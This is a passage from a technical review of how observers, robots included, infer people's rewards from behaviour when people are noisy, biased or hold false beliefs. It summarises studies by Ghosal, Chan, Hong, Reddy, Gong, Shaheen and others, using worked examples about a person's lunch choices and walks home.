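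The error does more harm when something fixes the scale. Suppose Ruth knows the true odds, has a beta of 1 and values noodles at 5, so she sets out on 38% of days. The observer knows that a canteen meal is worth 1 to her and going hungry is worth 0. With unlimited data, his estimate of what noodles are worth depends on the beta he assumes:

| Assumed beta | Inferred value of noodles |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −10 |
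| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 5 |
| 5 | 9 |
| Very high | Close to 10 |

If he assumes she is careless, he has to infer that she strongly dislikes noodles to explain why she stays in as often as she does. If he assumes she is careful, he concludes that she finds the two lunches almost equally good, since she divides her days between them.

With little data, the main danger is overconfidence. A higher beta makes one trip to the noodle shop stronger evidence that the person loves noodles, even if the trip was a mistake. At a beta of 10, the trip favours a value of 20 over the true value of 5 by 149 to 1.

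Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured this effect in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and an observer inferred how much they valued each of four colours. All the candidate reward functions had the same overall size, so rescaling could not hide a wrong beta. The people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of runs, or stopped a robot partway through a run. The observer first estimated their beta from feedback they gave while pursuing four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback.

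When the feedback was very noisy, a fitted beta did far better than the usual default of 1, and about as well as the true beta. Overestimating beta did more damage than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. They prove that if the person makes a poor choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises.

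They also argue that guessing a low beta is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because the true reward function is then a best fit whatever beta the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the claim is not true in general. If Ruth eats in the canteen every day, a Boltzmann observer will always find a value of 0 for noodles more probable than 5, because the lower value makes her consistency less surprising. In a related exception from their own results, a default beta that was too low still led to good behaviour, but the inferred rewards were further from the true numbers. The advice therefore suits a robot that will act on a few pieces of feedback in a familiar setting better than it suits an observer who wants to know how much someone values noodles.

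Beta also affects what kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, which is a choice among all possible runs, reveals more than a comparison of two runs only when the person is careful. Careless people usually demonstrate one of the many uninformative runs, while a robot can choose two runs that are informative to compare. A robot that assumes the wrong beta may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then misread it.

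They tested this with seven people. They made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. Fitting beta improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people got nearly right anyway. It helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

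One number for each kind of feedback may still be too coarse, since a driver can be steady on a motorway and erratic on ice. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces beta with a function of the state, beta(s), which multiplies the reward in each state. Both factors are weighted sums of the same features, so we can't tell from one person's data which factor is the reward and which is the skill. Lerner proposes studying several people with the same goal and different skills, and treating the factor they share as the reward. This fails if they also share a weakness. The work is preliminary. The method recovered the settings of a simulated agent in a small grid, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments on human data.

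### Writing a bias into the value calculation

A more direct approach is to model the bias itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) do this in *Human irrationality* by altering the Bellman update, the equation that gives the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the highest, over the available actions, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ V(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states, P is their probability, and γ is the discount factor. A perfectly rational person uses this equation with the true P and a γ close to 1. Changing different parts of the equation models different errors. Replacing "the highest" with a softer average gives Boltzmann rationality. Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, models a short-sighted person. Changing r models someone who feels losses more strongly than gains, as prospect theory describes. Replacing the sum of present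 and future rewards with something closer to their maximum models someone who judges an experience by its most intense moment.

Two of the changes affect the odds. For the illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale so that they add up to one:

believed P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ

As n grows, the person becomes certain that the most likely result will happen. As n approaches zero, all possible results seem equally likely. A large n captures the feeling that the world is predictable, but it doesn't make people hopeful. If n is 2, Ruth's 10% chance of a table seems to her like about 1%.

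Optimism has a separate formula, which inflates the probability of good results:

believed P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (r + γ V(s′)))

A person with a positive ω is an optimist, and one with a negative ω is a pessimist. If Ruth values noodles at 5, an ω of 0.36 makes her treat a 10% chance of getting them as 40%. If she values them at 10, the same ω makes her treat it as 80%. The size of an optimist's error therefore depends on the rewards the observer is trying to infer.

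Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, at many levels of severity. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check inferences against it. Their main test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions, and each action could lead to either of two states. Leaving three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible levels, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, so none of its errors came from approximations.

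They scored the observer by log loss, the average of −log(probability he gives to the true reward function), where lower is better. An observer who ignores the data and gives each of the 64 candidates an equal probability scores log 64, or 4.16.

### Wrong models and informative biases

When the observer treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10, its inferences were in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. A log loss above 4.16 means that the observer typically gave the truth a lower probability than the 1 in 64 it started with. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the differences between biases did when the observer modelled each bias correctly. Chan and colleagues also found serious harm from the wrong model in a driving simulation.

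In one example, a small grid has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person walks to the bottom reward because the top one is further away than they plan ahead. The Boltzmann observer assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the top reward can't be much larger than the bottom one.

Part of the harm may come from setting beta to 10, which assumes a careful person and so leads the observer to draw strong conclusions from 30 steps of consistent error. Log loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily. The experiment shows that a common default can be worse than making no inference, but not that every Boltzmann model would be.

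Chan and colleagues were also surprised to find that an observer who knew the person's bias exactly often learned more from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour. This was true for at least one level of severity of every type of irrationality except the prospect-theory one. With 30 steps of data, the most informative people were optimists with ω at 3.16, followed by people with n at 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula, and then Boltzmann-rational people with a beta of 10. An n of 0.1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, since it makes odds of 90 to 10 feel like 55 to 45.

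Ruth's lunches show how a bias can be informative. If she chooses perfectly and knows the odds, she eats in the canteen whenever noodles are worth less than 10 to her, so an observer can't tell whether they are worth 0 or 5. If she is an optimist with ω at 0.36, she sets out for the noodle shop every day if noodles are worth 5 to her and never if they are worth 0. An observer who knew about her optimism could tell these two values apart after one lunch, but one who didn't know and saw her set out for the noodle shop would conclude that noodles were worth at least 10.

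Chan and colleagues prove that the difference in how much behaviour reveals about reward can be as large as possible. In one of their examples, the first action brings a reward of 1, 2, 3 or more, and the second brings nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choice reveals nothing about the size of the reward. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × reward)), so how often they take it reveals the reward exactly, but only if the observer knows beta.

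The driving replication used a simulated driver merging between two slower cars. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The observer started with a 25% chance of being right. The second column below converts the log losses into typical probabilities. The last two columns come from a separate method that produces a single best estimate.

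| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same direction) | Return from acting on the inferred rewards (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference. Conditions in the replication were favourable, because Chan and colleagues started the single-estimate method's search at the true rewards to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer. The simulation also moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so even its most far-sighted driver planned only 0.7 seconds ahead.

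The observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it in this way, but a less precise model is enough to avoid the worst errors. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its severity often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning limit, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

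Learning the bias from data is harder. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, including any biases. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

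### Fitting beta to a biased person

Fitting beta is an easier alternative, and Ghosal and colleagues tested it on three of these biases. Their simulated people chose according to their own distorted values, with a beta of 1. The observer, who knew nothing about the distortion, either assumed a beta of 1 or fitted beta in the calibration stage.

Fitting beta helped when people were short-sighted or judged by the most intense moment. When people had both biases at once, it reduced the observer's regret from 0.37 to 0.11, where 0 means acting as well as if he knew the true rewards and 1 means acting at random. Knowing the biases exactly would have reduced it to 0.05. Fitting beta also helped with both biases in a simple driving simulator.

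For optimism, fitting beta made no difference, and regret grew as people became more optimistic or more pessimistic. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting beta varied widely between reward functions, so a value from the calibration stage didn't carry over to the real task. For example, if Ruth has an ω of 0.36 and a beta of 5, the best fit to her choices is about 3.9 when the calibration task sets the value of noodles at 2. If the value is 5, the best fit is zero, because she nearly always makes the worse choice. If the value is 20, the trip is the better choice, her optimism makes her even surer of it, and the best fit is about 94.

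At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann model fit well. For very short-sighted people, the model fitted closely and the best beta hardly varied, but the observer still did worse than one who knew the bias. All the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so the observer couldn't tell from the fit which was right.

### When better models guarantee better rewards

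No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of recordings, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true rewards are very far from the ones the observer infers. They give this person a strong attraction to a tiny range of actions around each recorded action. These ranges are so narrow that the attraction hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but they contain everything the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a person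 unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits and calculated at the true rewards. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. With unlimited data, if the fit curves by at least c, true rewards at a distance d from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least c × d² / 2. They can't fit worse than the best by more than the divergence, so d can't be large when the divergence is small.

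This bound is consistent with the results of Chan and colleagues. Under the bound, errors shrink as the model approaches the truth, but Chan and colleagues tested models that were far from it. When Ruth believes the odds are 40%, she sets out on 99% of days, while a model with her true values and the true odds predicts 8%. With a divergence that large, the observer can infer 20 instead of 5 without violating the bound.

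The bound also rests on two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function fits the data best, which was not true for the very short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' tests. The second is strong log-concavity, which guarantees that c is above zero. In practice, strong log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

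The two papers also measure error differently. When an observer is almost certain of a reward one level away from the right one, squared error is small because the estimate is close to the truth, but log loss can be very large.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues replace the divergence with something easier to interpret. If the person is wrong about the odds, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest error in the believed odds)

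In the paper's grid tasks, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, the guarantee multiplies the error by 75,000. It is therefore informative only when the person's beliefs are almost perfect.

Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. As the person became more short-sighted, or more inclined to underestimate the risk of being pushed off course, the error in the inferred value grew slowly and steadily with the divergence.

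Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the way the player flew. The observer's errors again grew gradually when simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. Finally, ten people played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then changed the observer's model in stages from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more like the human players.

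This is good evidence that inferences don't suddenly get worse as the model approaches the correct one. But each stage moved the model straight towards the right answer, which researchers can't do when they don't know what the bias is. Both games also had only one number to infer, so the observer had few ways to be wrong.

### When more caution looks like less

Log-concavity can fail even in an ordinary model of choice. Economists often estimate how much people dislike risk by adding Boltzmann noise, which they call logit noise, to the expected utility of each option. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that beyond a certain level of risk aversion, this model gives a more risk-averse person a higher probability of gambling.

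In their example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), where ρ measures risk aversion, and zero means that the person cares only about the average payoff. The gamble is worth $6.90 on average, so someone with a ρ of zero prefers it. Anyone with a ρ above about 0.19 prefers the sure $5. The formula, with beta at 1, gives these probabilities:

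| Risk aversion (ρ) | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

Someone with a ρ of 5 is far more averse to risk than someone with a ρ of 0.75, but the model predicts that the first person will gamble twice as often. As ρ rises, the utility function flattens and the differences in utility between options shrink, while the noise stays the same size. The person still prefers the safe option just as firmly, but because the difference in utility is small, the model predicts that they will choose almost as if they were indifferent.

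An observer who sees someone gamble 33% of the time can't tell whether their risk aversion, ρ, is 2 or about 0.3. If someone refuses this gamble every time, the best estimate of ρ is 0.75, however much they really dislike risk, because that value makes refusal most likely. Above it, the model predicts more gambling as risk aversion rises. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, with either of the two standard families of utility function and any noise of this general kind. It starts at lower levels of risk aversion when the payoffs are larger.

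Their remedy is to put the noise on ρ instead of on the utilities. The person's risk aversion then varies from day to day, and they gamble whenever that day's ρ is below 0.19. The more risk-averse they are on average, the less often they gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average estimate of ρ was 0.66 with noise on the utilities and 0.75 with noise on ρ. The gap was wider among the most cautious people, with estimates of 1.46 and 1.87.

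## What if the person misjudges the odds?

The formulas for optimism and the illusion of control use a single adjustable number to distort every probability in the same way. Real misunderstandings are less uniform. Someone may think that one stretch of path is slippery when it isn't, or that two of a robot's controls are swapped, and be right about everything else. Several groups of researchers therefore use behaviour to estimate both a person's rewards and how that person believes actions affect the world. Behaviour alone is rarely enough to tell the two apart, so each method needs an extra assumption.

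### The detour

Ruth walks home beside a canal. The towpath is the shortest way, and the road adds four steps, where a step is one square on the observer's map. Each step costs her 1, and falling in would cost her C. If she thinks she has a chance p of slipping on the towpath, she expects to lose p × C by using it, so the road is the better choice when

p × C > 4

Someone who puts the chance at 5% should take the road if a fall would cost more than 80. Someone who puts it at 40% should take the road if a fall would cost more than 10. With beta at 1, the Boltzmann model gives these figures:

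| Believed chance of slipping | Cost of a fall | Expected loss on the towpath | Evenings on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 25 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | Nearly 100% |

The first two rows match exactly. As with Ruth's lunches, her choices reveal only the product, 10, and not the two numbers behind it.

Now suppose that the towpath has a rough surface and nobody ever slips on it. Ruth doesn't know this and puts the chance of a fall at 40%. A fall is worth −25 to her, and each step is worth −1. The observer knows that the towpath is safe and assumes that she knows it too. His model predicts that she will take the road on about 2% of evenings, but she takes it almost every time. He can't explain this by making a fall worse, because he multiplies its value by zero. He can only change the value of a step, and the best fit is +1.5 instead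 of −1, so he concludes that Ruth enjoys detours. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, warn that a robot may make this mistake and learn that people prefer longer paths when they are avoiding a safe shortcut that they believe is dangerous. A robot that planned Ruth's errands with the inferred reward would take the longest route it could find, even with no water nearby.

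If the towpath carries a small real risk, the observer puts the error into the cost of a fall instead:

inferred cost = true cost × believed chance / true chance

When the true chance is 1%, the observer infers that a fall would cost Ruth 1,000, which is 40 times too much. If she is overconfident, he infers too low a cost. Suppose she thinks the chance is 1% when it is 10%, and a fall would cost her 200. She uses the towpath on 88% of evenings, and the observer infers a cost of 20. A robot guiding her home with this estimate would keep her on the towpath until the chance of slipping passed 20%, but given the true cost of 200, she would want to leave it at 2%.

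### When the observer doesn't know the odds

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) has three unknowns: the person's rewards, the odds they believe in and the real odds. The person's choices depend on the rewards and the believed odds, while what happens next depends only on the real odds. Only the choices are therefore evidence about beliefs. If nothing links the believed odds to the real ones, the observer still can't separate p from C.

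In their experiments, Herman and colleagues provide the link by assuming that the person knows the real odds. Their method then solves a different problem, in which the observer doesn't know the odds. Demonstrators avoid bad places, so recordings contain few examples of what happens there, but the observer can learn about the odds from the avoidance. If he knows that a fall would mean a loss of 200 for Ruth, and trusts her judgement, her detours suggest that the chance of slipping is above 2%, even if he has never seen anyone use the towpath.

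The method uses the equations of maximum causal entropy IRL, but adjusts the odds the person is assumed to believe, as well as the rewards, to make the recording more probable. For example, raising the believed chance of slipping lowers the value of the towpath and makes the person more likely to take the road.

Herman and colleagues tested a method that estimates both the rewards and the odds, using a grid laid over a satellite image. A simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest, so a shortcut through the trees was risky. The method had to estimate 45 numbers describing the odds, as well as the rewards. It needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy IRL, which used odds estimated separately from the recorded moves. It also did better when the researchers transferred the estimated rewards and odds to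 a second map. A method derived from the older maximum entropy formula did worse than both, and the researchers suggest this is probably because it doesn't fully account for chance. The traveller always knew the true odds, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when someone has a false belief about them.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, also consider an observer who doesn't know the odds. Their methods don't estimate the odds. One calculates the value of each action from the steps that followed it in the recordings. Tossou and Dimitrakakis also assume that the demonstrator acts almost as well as possible in the real environment.

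The same assumption is easy to miss in methods that learn directly from recorded results. In the study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, readers decide whether to continue partly by predicting the next episode. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it isn't clear how to specify or estimate those predictions. The study's method instead uses the episodes that actually followed, which amounts to assuming that readers' expectations are right on average, an assumption economists call rational expectations. If this assumption is wrong, a reader who enjoys an episode but stops because they mistakenly expect the story to get worse will look like one who didn't enjoy it.

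### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

An observer can separate p from C by fixing C. Suppose Ruth plays a game on the same towpath, in which she loses exactly 20 points for a slip and 1 for each step. If she puts the chance of slipping at 5%, she expects to lose one point to slipping on the towpath, and takes the road in only 5% of rounds. If she puts it at 40%, she expects to lose eight, and takes the road in 98% of rounds. A few rounds are enough to show which belief she holds. The observer can then use that belief to work out how bad a real fall would be for her.

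Reddy and colleagues build on this idea in a method called inverse soft Q-learning. The person first performs training tasks with known rewards. The computer fits a separate Q to each task but a single set of believed dynamics to all of them. It looks for the values that minimise

sum of −log π(a | s) + (ρ / 2) × sum of δ(s, a)²

where

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of (R + γ V(s′)) under the believed dynamics

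The log term makes Q fit the recorded actions. The squared term penalises any Q that is inconsistent with the known rewards and the believed dynamics, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Without this constraint, Q could fit the actions perfectly without revealing anything about the person's beliefs. When there are too many states to list, the method applies the constraint to a random sample of them and assumes that the person expects each action to have only one possible result.

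Knowing the rewards isn't always enough to infer what the person believes, because recordings from a single training task also fit a belief that whatever the person did would lead to the best possible next state. Reddy and colleagues rule this out by using several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that the person only mixes up the effects of real actions. The person may then think that the left button does what the down button does, but not that it does something no button can do.

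Both remedies were tested on simulated users with scrambled controls in a seven-by-seven grid, where any square could be the target. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The limit on beliefs helped when a user had the same mix-up everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up changed from place to place. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and the method recovered that belief.

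The simulations also showed that maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards of a user with scrambled controls under the assumption that the user knew the real dynamics. It recovered them accurately when it used the user's beliefs about the dynamics, learned from the training tasks. A variant of the method from Herman and colleagues that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

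### Twelve people and a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on people, using it to help them with a task rather than to infer their rewards. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the training tasks. By the method's estimate, their actions would have made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces. An assistant then used the estimated beliefs to predict what effect a player expected from each command, and replaced that command with the one whose real effect was closest.

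With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out the actions they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Each person played both with and without help, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the estimated dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed in them. Assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help someone who understood the physics but couldn't react fast enough. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The "known" rewards were the game's scoring rules, including penalties for speed and tilt, and players may have cared less about speed and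 tilt than those penalties implied. The physics were deterministic, so players could misjudge forces but didn't have to estimate any odds.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together from ratings

Outside games, observers rarely have tasks with known rewards. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, use people's ratings of a robot to estimate rewards and beliefs together. In their example, a vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it can get stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for good behaviour.

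Their method, GeReL, predicts ratings from the formula

rating = highest possible rating × (π(a1 | s1) × … × π(an | sn))^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the person would want the robot to follow if their beliefs about it were true. A robot gets a high rating when it does what the person would have told it to do. If the person would have chosen the robot's two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean in the formula is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the rating is 3 out of 5.

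A person's false belief can lead an observer to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach the top of a grid but thinks its up and down commands are swapped. They will give high ratings to runs in which the robot uses the "down" command, because they expect that command to move it up. An observer who assumes they understand the commands will conclude that they want the robot at the bottom.

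Gong and Zhang simulated this mistake and a second one, in which the person had all four directions mixed up. One corner of the grid had a reward of 5 and another had a penalty of −5. The table shows the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Treatment of beliefs | Up and down swapped | All four directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Estimated | 12.17 | 12.61 |
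| Variant of the method from Herman and colleagues | Estimated | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed | Assumed correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Assumed correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down swapped, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. The simulated people never revised their beliefs, but a real person who saw the robot going down might realise their mistake.

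Instead of known rewards, GeReL uses priors, which are assumptions about how plausible each reward and belief is before any ratings arrive. The prior for the reward weights is a normal distribution whose spread the researchers choose. The prior for each set of believed odds is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. The computer draws pairs of rewards and beliefs, predicts the ratings each pair would produce, and shifts towards pairs whose predictions match the real ratings. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique, and that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes this problem worse. If several pairs fit the ratings equally well, the choice between them depends on the priors.

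Gong and Zhang also ran a study in which people rated a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a simpler mobile robot. Each group had 12 people after the researchers removed careless responses. Before seeing the robot act, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while using an umbrella (an average of 3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047), although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

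GeReL used the ratings that followed to infer that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, which agreed with their answers. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry. This error reversed the comparison between two groups, which is less dramatic than mistaking one person's likes for dislikes. Each group was small and rated only seven demonstrations, and the researchers checked what people really wanted with only one survey question.

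### Choosing how much to trust the person's beliefs

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make trust in the person's beliefs an adjustable number, λ. They look for the rewards and beliefs that give the highest average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ × log (believed chance of s′, given s and a)

When λ is near zero, only the choices matter, and the method can attribute to the person any belief that makes those choices look sensible. A large λ favours beliefs that predict what really happened, which is close to assuming that the person knows the odds.

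Wei and colleagues show the effect in a five-by-five grid, where simulated demonstrators who knew the rules walked to one corner. With λ at 0.001, the method inferred that they believed in impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. It also gave the correct corner only a 21% probability of being the target. With λ at 0.5 or 10, it inferred fewer impossible moves, and the probability rose to just over 40%. The impossible moves tend to point towards the goal because an action looks attractive if it leads to a large reward, but also if the person is too hopeful about where it leads.

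The λ term applies only to steps that appear in the recordings. Ruth never uses the towpath, so unless she judges its surface by that of other paths, even a very large λ provides no information about how slippery she thinks it is. The estimate of that belief then depends on the first term, which favours beliefs that make the actions she didn't take look worse, since those make her actual choices more probable. The method would therefore tend to infer that she thinks the towpath is dangerous. This is true of Ruth, but the method would give the same result for someone who simply liked the road.

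Wei and colleagues consider this pessimism an advantage because they mainly want to train robots that behave well. A robot that expects bad outcomes where it has no data will stay close to what the demonstrator did. On a standard set of simulated walking and hopping robots, their methods outperformed the alternatives in six of nine settings. These results are evidence that the robots behave well, but not that the methods infer beliefs correctly. They suggest finding suitable priors for biased human demonstrators as future work.

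### A randomised trial of beliefs and feedback

These methods all assume that people's beliefs about the dynamics affect their feedback. Shaheen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a grid and fetch a cookie without falling into a hole.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a grid that looked either grassy or icy. They also randomly assigned written instructions, which said either that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe, or that the ground was slippery and Elfie could fall. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip if she walked beside the holes, and gave three types of feedback in random order. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging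 points on it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again from there.

To score the feedback, Shaheen and colleagues compared each person's routes with computer-generated routes for stable and slippery ground. They calculated these with a penalty of 1 for each step, a reward of 10 for the cookie and a penalty of 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, each square beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, an expected loss of about 33, so the best routes stay well away from the holes. On stable ground, the best routes can go straight past them.

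The researchers then estimated how much of the instructions' effect on feedback passed through beliefs. On the grassy grid, people who read the safe instructions rated slipping 1.326 standard deviations less likely than people who read the danger instructions did. Among people with the same instructions, those who rated slipping one standard deviation more likely gave feedback that was, on average, 0.448 standard deviations closer to the slippery-ground routes. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the change in feedback that passed through beliefs. The direct effect is the rest of the change. Negative numbers mean that the safe instructions moved feedback towards the shorter routes.

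| Appearance of the ground | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grassy | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Icy | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

Both intervals exclude zero, which supports the idea that beliefs influence feedback. Adding the two effects suggests that beliefs account for about 56% of the instructions' influence on the grassy grid and 33% on the icy one.

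The direct effects are harder to interpret. The danger instructions began with "BE CAREFUL!", which may have made people care more about a fall as well as expect one. In that case, the instructions also changed the reward, which the researchers meant to keep fixed. Some participants may also have drawn the route they thought the researchers wanted. A single question on a five-point scale is a rough measure of belief, so part of the direct effect may come from beliefs it didn't capture.

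The indirect effects also have a weakness, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but couldn't assign beliefs. A naturally cautious person may both rate the edge as risky and choose the long way round, even if neither causes the other. Shaheen and colleagues adjusted for beliefs and route choices measured before they gave the instructions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

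The researchers found no clear difference between the three types of feedback, and concluded that switching from one to another would not remove the effect of a false belief. They also found no clear difference between the grassy and icy grids, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.641 to 0.102, so the difference could still be large.

Participants never saw a plan carried out. This kept their beliefs from changing during the games, but people who work with real robots can often watch the results and learn from them. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always help, because a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would prove them wrong. The trial also used a simple grid and blunt instructions, while misunderstandings about a real car or robot may be subtler.

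Shaheen and colleagues did not fit a reward function to the feedback either, so their trial shows that beliefs change what people tell a robot, but not how badly a method that ignored those beliefs would misjudge what people want. Fitting rewards separately to the feedback from the safe and danger groups would give an estimate of that error, since both groups had the same goal. They have published their anonymised data, which others could use to try this.

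## Can more data settle who or what is to blame?

Shaheen and colleagues could trace a change in feedback to their instructions because they had given every participant the same goal. An observer with only recordings can't hold anything fixed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that watching for longer or in more places won't narrow the explanations to one unless the observer also assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do.

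### One behaviour, any reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, including skill, biases and false beliefs about the odds. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy and the true transition probabilities, to set aside problems caused by too little data.

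Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because any R can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever rewards it receives. If Ruth eats in the canteen every day, for example, the four pairs of planner and reward function in the table fit her behaviour perfectly, as does the true pair.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and eats in the canteen out of habit |
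| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does |
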